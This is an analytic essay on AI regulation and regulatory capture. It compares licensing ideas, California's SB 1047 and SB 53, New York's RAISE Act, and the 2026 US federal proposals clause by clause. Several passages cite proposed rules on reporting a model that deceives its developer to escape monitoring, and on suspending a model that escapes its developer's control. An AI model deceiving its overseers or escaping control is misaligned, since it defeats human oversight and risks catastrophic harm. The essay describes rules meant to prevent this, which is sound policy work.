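At the May hearing, Montgomery proposed the strictest rules for the riskiest uses of AI, including tests for bias. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether Congress should create an agency to regulate the technology, she said she didn't think so, though some AI tools might need a license. She later agreed that she could imagine a need for a specialized agency. IBM mostly supplied AI to other businesses and had no consumer chatbot, so licenses for the developers of giant models would have done little to protect it from competitors. But it too recommended measures it had already paid for. Montgomery said companies should appoint a head of AI ethics and set up an ethics board, as IBM had done.

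That June, Google argued against a "Department of AI" in comments to the Commerce Department, which received more than 1,400 comments in all. The theory suggests Google was the company most likely to side with OpenAI, since it had the money, researchers and data centers to meet almost any standard. Newsio (2023) reported that Google preferred a "hub-and-spoke" system in which an agency like NIST would advise the regulators of each sector. OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI* reported that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said regulators needed to understand the particular problems of each industry. Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* reported that the leading AI companies agreed on the need for regulation but not on which agency should be in charge.

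Google may also have had a commercial reason to object. It was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, and a new agency might have taken OpenAI's methods as the standard. If so, whether a company expects to shape the rule predicts its position better than its wealth does.

Meta had more to lose from licensing. In July 2023 it released Llama 2, a model that almost anyone could download and modify. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) describes such releases as the core of Meta's corporate strategy. Microsoft's plan would have made that strategy illegal once Llama became capable enough. Meta's opposition follows from its investment, like that of a chemical company forced by a new rule to rebuild its plant. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture.

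Marc Andreessen, cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a similar accusation in Yandle's terms in a June 2023 essay. He called sincere believers in AI's dangers the "Baptists" and executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel the "bootleggers". His firm owned stakes in many start-ups that might have had to compete with licensed developers or get licenses themselves. In December 2023 it led a large investment in Mistral, a French company that released open models. The firm's warning about barriers to entry served its own interests, but it could still have been right.

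### Whether licensing could work

*Certified Safe* (2024) argues in detail for licensing, using a process based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would need authorization before training a model above a large compute threshold. It would describe the model, estimate how its abilities would develop and agree to safety measures. During training, the regulator would list what the developer had to demonstrate before release, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each requirement. If the results satisfied the regulator, it would issue a document setting out how the developer could deploy the model and what safety work it had to continue.

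*Certified Safe* argues that requiring government approval suits AI because few companies can afford to train the models it would cover, and they all follow similar steps. Approval would also give the government information that only developers have. The strongest evidence for it is the FAA's record of two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. But aviation regulators know what to test. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that AI regulators would still need a complete list of requirements for a safe model and reliable experiments to show that a model meets them. A developer might also evade approval by using a model only inside the company.

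The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety assessment of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, though neither crash counts in the American safety record because both happened abroad. AI regulation could run a similar risk, since a regulator would probably also depend on the staff of the few frontier developers for expertise.

Tom Wheeler, who wrote the Brookings article, chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017. The agency oversees more than three million licenses to use radio frequencies, and Wheeler concluded from running it that a license is above all a way to exclude others. Broadcasters at first had duties to promote competition and a diversity of voices, but over time the industry got these weakened or removed, while the licenses gave their holders economic and political power. He also thought AI licenses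 would be easy to evade, because anyone can modify a free open-source model, much as pirate broadcasters can set up a station with a laptop and a cheap transmitter.

The comparison with radio is imperfect because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so a broadcasting license has to exclude somebody, whereas an AI regulator could approve every developer that passed its tests. Wheeler's point about eroding obligations applies to both kinds of license, though. He wanted to keep the expert agency and safety standards from Altman's proposal but apply the standards to all AI providers, including the small developers Altman wanted to spare. It therefore isn't obvious that Wheeler's alternative would be better for competition. Brookings discloses that Google, Meta and Microsoft are among its donors and says they did not influence the article.

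Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examined licensing along with disclosure, registration and auditing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They argued that such proposals often do not match the harm they are meant to prevent, and that goals such as safety, privacy and accuracy can conflict. They also doubted that the government had the technical means and institutions to make these proposals work. This is a serious problem for licensing, because an agency that cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one may still keep competitors out.

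Supporters of licensing accept much of this. Amodei told the Senate that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and asked for money to develop it. *Certified Safe* recommends better tests as an urgent step before approval begins. Supporters and critics disagree mainly about whether the government should commit to licensing while the tests are still poor. If it waits, dangerous models may arrive first, but if it acts early, it may have to rely on the leading companies' own tests.

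### California's SB 1047

Congress did not pass a licensing law, and state legislators proposed rules of their own.

| Bill | Developers it covered | Main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, final version | Those training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million | Follow a written safety plan, be able to shut down copies under their control, hire an outside auditor every year | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
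| SB 53, California | Those training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for those above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | Those that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models | Follow a written safety plan, report serious incidents, withhold models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes |

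None of these bills would have required a license. Developers would have written their own safety plans and decided for themselves whether to release a model, though the state could have taken them to court afterward. One might have expected a company that sincerely wanted licensing in 2023 to accept the bills.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in an August 2024 letter from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that the letter did not criticize any specific provision. Two former OpenAI employees pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed it. OpenAI's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's testimony, but none of the several Senate bills it had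 recently endorsed included licensing.

In 2023, Amodei wanted the government to stop models that failed its tests. In July 2024, Anthropic asked Wiener to remove a proposed state agency from his bill and to stop the state from penalizing developers before any harm had occurred. It argued that safety practices were still too new for officials to prescribe, and that the state should hold a company responsible if a catastrophe happened and its safety plan had been inadequate. After Wiener made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain.

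Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. Meta argued that the bill would discourage open release by holding developers responsible for what others did with their models. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had entered the market in 2023, supported it. He had warned about AI for years, but the bill would also have constrained OpenAI, which he was suing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it targeted only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

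The opposition to SB 1047 fits Singla's finding that large companies usually resist rules that apply only to them. Because the bill exempted most start-ups, it would have exposed large developers to lawsuits while giving them little protection from new competitors. A company that wanted to keep new competitors out would have asked for a lower threshold for coverage, and the large developers do not appear to have done so publicly.

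### Altman's change of position

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to exempt AI companies from state regulation in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Two months later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected mandatory approval before release, saying it would threaten America's lead in AI. That approval would have been federal, so OpenAI's preference for federal rules cannot explain why he rejected it.

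Politics and competition had both changed. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and his administration opposed strict rules. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong reasoning model that anyone could download. An American license would have delayed OpenAI but not DeepSeek, putting OpenAI at a disadvantage rather than raising its rival's costs.

OpenAI's testing practices had also changed. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. A rule requiring months of testing would have been a small burden on OpenAI in 2023 but a large one in 2025. This does not prove that Altman's earlier request was insincere, but it suggests that his support weakened as the burden on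 OpenAI grew.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the liability provisions. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, saying that it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would advance before Congress agreed on one. The company also said that the bill would legally require practices that leading developers already followed, and that without it, competition might tempt them to cut back on those practices. OpenAI had given this argument some support in April, when it revised its safety policy to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

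Anthropic had published a safety policy two years earlier, so complying with the law would cost it little more. But by 2025 its largest competitors had published similar policies. The law mainly stopped them from abandoning these policies, which benefits a company that intends to keep its own. It did little to exclude anyone, because developers with less than $500 million in revenue were exempt from most of the duties.

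OpenAI neither endorsed SB 53 nor campaigned openly against it. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or an agreement with the federal government's AI testing center. OpenAI had done both. Meta had refused to sign the EU code, so this policy would have been less useful to it. OpenAI behaved much as the theory predicts by asking California to recognize work it had already done.

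After Newsom signed the law, OpenAI welcomed it as a step toward harmony with federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step toward balanced regulation. That August, Meta had announced a political fund to support California candidates who favored light AI regulation. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs praised the provisions that took account of start-ups, but warned that regulating how companies develop AI could drive out start-ups and entrench the largest companies.

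Anthropic was less enthusiastic about New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025, its cofounder Jack Clark said the company had no official position but worried that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor, replied that he had written it to exempt them. An incumbent seeking a barrier to entry would be unlikely to raise this concern, although Clark may have been using small companies to argue for a narrower bill. Governor Hochul's changes brought the act much closer to SB 53, and both OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support while calling for a federal law. Both companies had accepted disclosure rules in two states, and neither was asking those states to require licenses.

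### The accusation against Anthropic

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of increasingly powerful AI. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was harming start-ups.

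Clark called the attack perplexing, and a week later Amodei published a longer reply. Amodei said that Anthropic preferred a uniform federal standard and had supported SB 53 because Congress had not acted. He said that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

Sacks was partly right about incentives. Anthropic had supported a rule that it already met, and talk of danger makes such a rule more likely to pass. In June it had also opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. But his claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for state regulation is weak. Anthropic had asked Wiener to soften SB 1047 and had criticized the RAISE Act, and advocacy groups had sponsored both California bills. Anthropic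 was indirectly connected to one cosponsor of SB 1047, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The center had received grants from Open Philanthropy, whose main funder was an early investor in Anthropic. This does not show that Anthropic directed the campaign.

Amodei's reply was also incomplete. Most of Anthropic's start-up customers build products on its models, so it gains when they do well. But a start-up that trains its own frontier model is a competitor, and a company can want to help its customers while holding back its competitors. SB 53's revenue threshold is a better defense. It protects both kinds of start-up until they are large, so the law would be a poor way to exclude competitors even if Anthropic wanted to.

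### Studies of industry influence

Two studies look beyond individual companies, and both find more effort to weaken or block AI rules than to tighten them. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is based on 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included congressional staff, academics and think tank members, and none worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. Most worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors, and one economist dismissed the idea of regulatory barriers to entry when a training run might cost a billion dollars.

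One former congressional staff member said that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that they can avoid spending more on compliance while their competitors have to catch up. This motive fits SB 53 closely. Others thought that some companies sincerely cared about safety. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies support regulation in public but much less so in private, and they question the sincerity of some accusations of capture that seem to serve the accuser's interests.

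In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts identified agenda-setting as an important channel of influence. Companies might, for example, argue that regulation would help China win an AI race, or offer their own safety policies as the model for a law. Experts mentioned direct advocacy, such as private meetings, in 13 interviews, industry's influence on academic research in 10, and donations in 4. One expert cited Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 pledge to support candidates who opposed what the firm considered misguided regulation.

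Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues chose their interviewees partly by convenience, so the counts may not represent expert opinion. The interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047, when few AI rules existed to defend or evade. They covered only harmful influence, so a company's useful advice to legislators would not appear in the results.

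In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and political donations to retaliation against whistleblowers, and searched for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from the researchers' own collection, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms, most often attempts to shape public debate or to avoid existing law. The most common justification, in 16 percent of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 percent.

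The 249 instances are those that journalists reported and the study's readers recognized as capture. Two people read each article separately. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles the researchers had collected but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles, so the choice of articles strongly affects the results. Birhane and colleagues also count suspected breaches of copyright and privacy law as capture, which Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition would mostly exclude. The study does not test whether the mechanisms changed any rules.

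The list of mechanisms also makes requests for stricter rules hard to identify, because it has no separate entry for companies that support a rule to burden competitors. None of the 11 recurring arguments found in the articles calls for tighter regulation. The study therefore offers good examples of how companies resist rules but little evidence on how often they seek rules as barriers to competitors.

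Political spending is consistent with the findings of both studies. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict AI regulation. That November it chose its first target, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

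## The US federal proposals of 2026, clause by clause

By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had both accepted state disclosure rules and were asking Congress for a national law. In June 2026 each company published an outline for such a law, and two members of Congress released a draft bill. A fourth text, a confidential bill that Anthropic had written and shown to lawmakers, leaked in October.

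### The four texts

OpenAI's blueprint, published on June 2, starts from California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois measure, SB 315. Congress would write their common requirements into federal law and then preempt the states, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, would become permanent and evaluate the most capable models before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) examined the blueprint line by line and asked what each provision would need to work.

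In the same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support preempting state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, moved her to act. On July 23 the two introduced the part on frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) names four cosponsors. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

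Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework and an essay by Dario Amodei eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. Politico published the leaked bill in October. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), but the two texts differ in important ways.

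| Clause | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Large developers and the most capable models, with no figures | Developers above 10^25 FLOP that also pass a revenue or spending test | Frontier developers, with duties that depend on size | Models above 10^25 FLOP |
| What they publish | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | The same, plus a risk report every six months | Model cards and risk-management frameworks | Test disclosures under one federal standard |
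| Who evaluates | CAISI before release, and a yearly auditor that the developer hires | At least one independent evaluator, perhaps paid from a common fund | Verifiers with a government license | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department, which the developer may pay |
| Who can block a model | Nobody | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
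| State laws displaced | Those on the same frontier risks | None, unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Frontier AI laws such as SB 53 | The same laws, plus state powers to suspend a model |

### Who is covered

OpenAI promised that its plan would not create unnecessary barriers for start-ups, but it did not propose a threshold. Khan points out that a start-up would still face the audit and the pre-release evaluation as a "tollbooth" when it reached the frontier. Whether the plan protects newcomers or incumbents therefore depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays for the audit and evaluation. OpenAI will be above any plausible threshold, so the vagueness does not hurt it, but a company just below the frontier cannot tell what requirements it would face.

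The FRONTIER Act would assign duties by developer size. Its sponsors describe it as aimed at a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) reserves outside assessments for "very large" frontier developers. It also defines AI-related development spending, which suggests that spending helps determine a developer's tier. The definition includes money for security and evaluation.

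Anthropic's framework would cover a developer only if it develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's and equal to the one in the EU's AI Act as adopted. The revenue threshold matches California's. The framework adds the spending test, which would cover a new laboratory with rich investors but no customers yet. Covering such a rival suits an incumbent, but it also has a safety rationale, because a model can be dangerous before its developer starts selling it.

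David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, objected to the proposed compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He wrote on October 17 that some ideas in the leaked draft could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He repeated the objection on November 30, arguing that the leading models take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a hundred times the threshold, and that better-funded laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

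Whether he is right depends mostly on whether the leaked draft kept the money test, which public accounts don't settle. 24/7 Wall St. describes only the compute threshold. Anthropic called the draft a translation of its framework, which suggests the test survived, but also said the draft left out some of what the company wanted.

If a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million, a run of 10^25 costs about $10 million, which many start-ups can raise. The table applies The Future Society's compliance estimate of about $1.4 million, and a figure ten times as high, to the smallest developers that each test would cover. The $1.4 million estimate was for a larger model under proposed European rules, so the first row may overstate the burden.

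| Developer | Size | Share if compliance costs $1.4 million | Share if it costs $14 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up just above the compute line, with no money test | $10 million training run | 14% | 140% |
| Smallest developer under the revenue test | $500 million a year | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| Smallest developer under the spending test | $1 billion a year | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Anthropic, at its revenue in early 2026 | $32.6 billion a year | 0.004% | 0.04% |

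Sacks's objection would be serious without a money test. The start-up would pay a share of its budget thousands of times larger than Anthropic's, and small, cheap models do compete with Anthropic's products. Sacks has argued that such models put pressure on closed-model companies by offering lower prices and faster answers. The money test makes his objection weak for now, because even the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai were probably below both money thresholds when they disclosed their research spending.

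Ball's word "eventually" is still partly justified. The revenue threshold would rise with inflation but not with the industry's growth, and $500 million is already only about 1.5 percent of Anthropic's yearly revenue. A software company that earns that much and retrains someone else's large open model might also count as a developer, depending on how Congress defined the term. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, which would address Ball's complaint about aging thresholds if the agency were willing to raise them.

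Sacks, a venture capitalist, has his own commercial interest in light rules for start-ups. In September he said that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability would burden a start-up less if it had little to lose in court, but it would also do little to deter that start-up from causing a catastrophe.

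### What developers must publish

The publication requirement would cost the companies that proposed it less than any other clause. OpenAI asks for public safety frameworks and transparency reports, largely as the three state laws do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. A federal version of those laws would therefore mostly require what the leading developers already do, as Anthropic had said of SB 53.

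Anthropic's framework would also require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months covering biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The report would have to cover models used only inside the company if they were substantially riskier than the public ones. Each year, developers would certify that they had followed their own safety frameworks, and they could be fined for material misrepresentations.

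Developers would have to report serious incidents to the government within 15 days. These include the theft of model weights and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke that behavior. Anthropic would have to report incidents that could embarrass it, though the reports would be exempt from public records laws.

Both companies' proposals would let developers redact trade secrets and security information. Khan warns that OpenAI's version would let a developer write the report and also decide what to withhold, using categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything". She suggests filing the complete report with a regulator. Anthropic proposed stricter limits on itself than OpenAI did, and these partly meet Khan's objection. An outside evaluator would see the unredacted report and publish an opinion on whether the redactions were justified.

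The reporting rules would do little to burden developers of open models. Khan notes that these developers cannot see what happens to a model after people download it, so they would have few incidents to report. If the clause had been designed to burden open competitors, it would have addressed this.

Anthropic's interest is easier to see in a security provision on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The government would create channels for covered developers to report attempts to copy their models this way, to the agency and to each other. Reaching the frontier by copying costs less, so the provision would protect the companies that are already there. It also has a safety rationale, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards.

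### Who evaluates, and who pays

OpenAI proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, that large developers hire an auditor every year, and that assessors certified by CAISI periodically examine matters such as internal use of powerful models. OpenAI already voluntarily lets CAISI test its models, so the first requirement would make an existing practice mandatory for OpenAI, while a rival without such an arrangement would have to set one up.

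Government testing would cost that rival less than private testing, because taxpayers would cover the agency's work. Khan reads the Obernolte-Trahan draft as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI. She argues that with only about five frontier developers, the government could do all the assessments itself, which might be faster and would avoid making auditors depend on the companies they audit. Private assessors make more sense when there are too many companies for the government to assess.

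Khan sees a larger risk in the standards. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with the developers, including a way to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI development. Some cooperation is unavoidable, since few people outside these companies know how to run such tests. But a company that helps choose the benchmark also helps decide which models count as dangerous, including its own. Newcomers would struggle to meet stricter definitions, while looser ones would spare all developers.

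The FRONTIER Act would rely on government-licensed private bodies called independent verification organizations. The June draft also set a penalty of $1 million per violation and drew industry complaints about its audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That sum would be trivial for Anthropic. The company's own framework would instead scale penalties with worldwide revenue, so the largest developers would pay the most.

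Anthropic's framework and its leaked draft differ on evaluators. The framework warns of "evaluator shopping", in which developers choose the evaluator who will ask least of them. It suggests that the government license or rate evaluators, assign the good ones at random and pay them from a pooled fund. Under the leaked draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could certify their own qualifications. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

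Safety advocates objected strongly. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) quoted Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expected auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The ban on payment by result would not prevent this competition. If an evaluator earned €410,000 a year, the amount The Future Society assumed for outside testing, and the developer could change evaluators every year, an unwelcome finding would put about €2 million in fees over five years at risk.

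This criticism and Sacks's partly offset each other. If audits became as cheap and undemanding as Bullock expects, they would not hinder a start-up much. Strict licensing would make audits more useful but more expensive, and it would then matter more who is covered. Anthropic's draft combined a low compute threshold with weak evaluators, which would be an odd choice if the company were trying to shut out competitors. The weak evaluators look more like what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

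Strict licensing could leave only a few qualified evaluators, and developers that already worked with them would be served first, as established device makers were under the EU's medical device rules. Anthropic concedes that a mature industry of independent evaluators does not yet exist, but its framework would require developers to hire an evaluator within six months of the law's passage.

### Who can block a model

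Anthropic's June proposals went furthest on blocking releases. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes and called for the government to block or reverse the release of a model that failed high safety standards. He wrote that disclosure had been the right policy while the risks were unclear, but that Mythos Preview, which had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", showed that it was time for binding rules.

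Under the framework, an agency could act on any of four grounds: the developer had not completed its reports or evaluation, the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the outcome, the evaluator had lacked time or access, or the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, stop it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The first three grounds concern procedure. A company with an experienced compliance staff could easily avoid them, but a newcomer with a safe model could be penalized for late paperwork.

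The framework also lists possible limits on the agency. It might have to go to court to impose a remedy, and it could not act on its own assessment of the risk. It would have to treat models of equal capability alike, and no developer could gain or lose for unrelated reasons. The last condition matters for competition because a government free to block any model could use that power to favor one company.

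OpenAI rejected any power to block releases. CAISI would recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings, explain its response and decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan observes that the requirement would be weakest when the agency was busiest, and that disclosure and liability cannot undo a catastrophe. She suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. The clause is consistent with Altman's 2025 testimony against government approval before release. It would place the same very light constraints on OpenAI and its rivals.

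The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's leaked draft define a disaster in almost the same way, as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, but they differ on who decides whether to suspend a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. Under the leaked draft, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that no other agency or official could suspend a model under the draft.

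Hashim explains why advocates thought the court procedure was worse than it looked. The department would have to make its own case, separate from any evaluator's findings, and the judge would not have to defer to either. The judge would also have to weigh the harm that a block would cause the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use, and concluded that stopping a model would probably be harder under the draft than under existing law.

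Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. Cimino said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it could not be so high that the government never did. He also said the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. That is hard to reconcile with a ban on suspension by any other agency, unless the text made an exception for those powers.

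Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted the reply and rejected the comparison. He argued that a workplace hazard is an ordinary danger, while losing control of an AI system may be permanent, so he wanted the government to stop the model first and argue afterward. He added that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. His point is strongest for models that could spread or be copied within days, since even a fast court case might end too late. A mistaken block would cost the developer weeks of sales, though a court could shorten the block.

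In response to another complaint that the casualty and damage thresholds were too high, Cimino said they came directly from California law. He agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them.

Anthropic had a particular reason to want a judge involved. Mowshowitz wrote that the government could already take down a model in practice, as it had done with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but that its ad hoc approach had damaged relations with allies. Hashim described the bill as the work of a company protecting itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. On this reading, Anthropic was trying to limit a rule that would apply to its own models. Limiting the rule would not raise any competitor's costs, and Anthropic would be among the first to benefit because it makes some of the strongest models.

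The company's motive may still have been reasonable. Amodei had asked for protection against political favoritism in June, before the draft existed, and an official with unchecked power to block models could do great harm to a company or to the public. But the company had other ways to guard against abuse. Its own framework suggested a provisional block that would lapse after a set time unless a court upheld it, which would have let the government act quickly while still giving the developer court review.

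### Which state laws Congress would displace

The June discussion draft would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that was much narrower than the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the Senate rejected in 2025. It could still have displaced all three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Hashim says the FRONTIER Act would still displace the state frontier laws but leave child-safety and some other laws in place.

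OpenAI wants preemption once a federal framework is in place. Khan mainly worries that preemption could come first. SB 53 is already in force, and Congress can override state laws like it on the day it passes a bill. But the tests, definitions and certified assessors in OpenAI's plan do not exist yet and could take years to develop. In the meantime, developers might answer to neither the states nor a working federal agency.

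Anthropic's framework took the opposite position. It said Congress should not preempt state law unless it enacts a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and even then only for the specific functions that regime takes over. Under the framework, courts would resolve doubts in the states' favor, and developers that complied with federal rules would get no immunity from state lawsuits.

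The leaked draft would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. According to Hashim, it was also written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so stronger rules would have needed another act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, argued that a law that preempts state laws should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

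Large developers have more to gain from this clause by avoiding conflicting duties and stricter future laws than by saving on paperwork. Hashim wrote in October that stronger state laws were imminent. The paperwork savings are too small to explain why the companies care about the clause. Even if three states each cost as much as Rinehart's highest estimate for New York and none of the work overlapped, compliance would cost about $1.7 million in the first year, which is trivial for OpenAI or Anthropic. Smaller developers would gain little, because the existing state laws exempt them from most duties.

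A bill may also need preemption to pass at all. Cimino said that some members of Congress had deep reservations about legislation that did not limit regulation at the state or federal level, and Obernolte had made preemption a condition of his own bill. Cimino said preemption should come in exchange for a national standard stronger and broader than what states could do alone. Mowshowitz replied that the leaked draft was nowhere near a "very strong federal standard", and the comparison with Anthropic's own framework supports him.

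On October 20 Stanciuc reported that Anthropic would rewrite the preemption clause, which Cimino had called "not precise enough". He wanted to make it clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating whether a laboratory can shut down its models. Hashim understood him to be suggesting that later proposals would address some of the other problems. The promise did not cover licensing evaluators or moving the first decision on blocking away from the courts, which were the advocates' other main complaints.

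Advocates did credit the draft with some improvements over the FRONTIER Act. Hashim praised its provisions on security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, called the bill "a bad joke" and argued that a company should not write the law that governs it. Wei and colleagues' interviewees had identified this kind of agenda-setting as a main channel of influence. Even a draft that lawmakers reject can shape the bill they eventually write, because it gives them clauses to amend.

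### Amodei's November proposals and the new Congress

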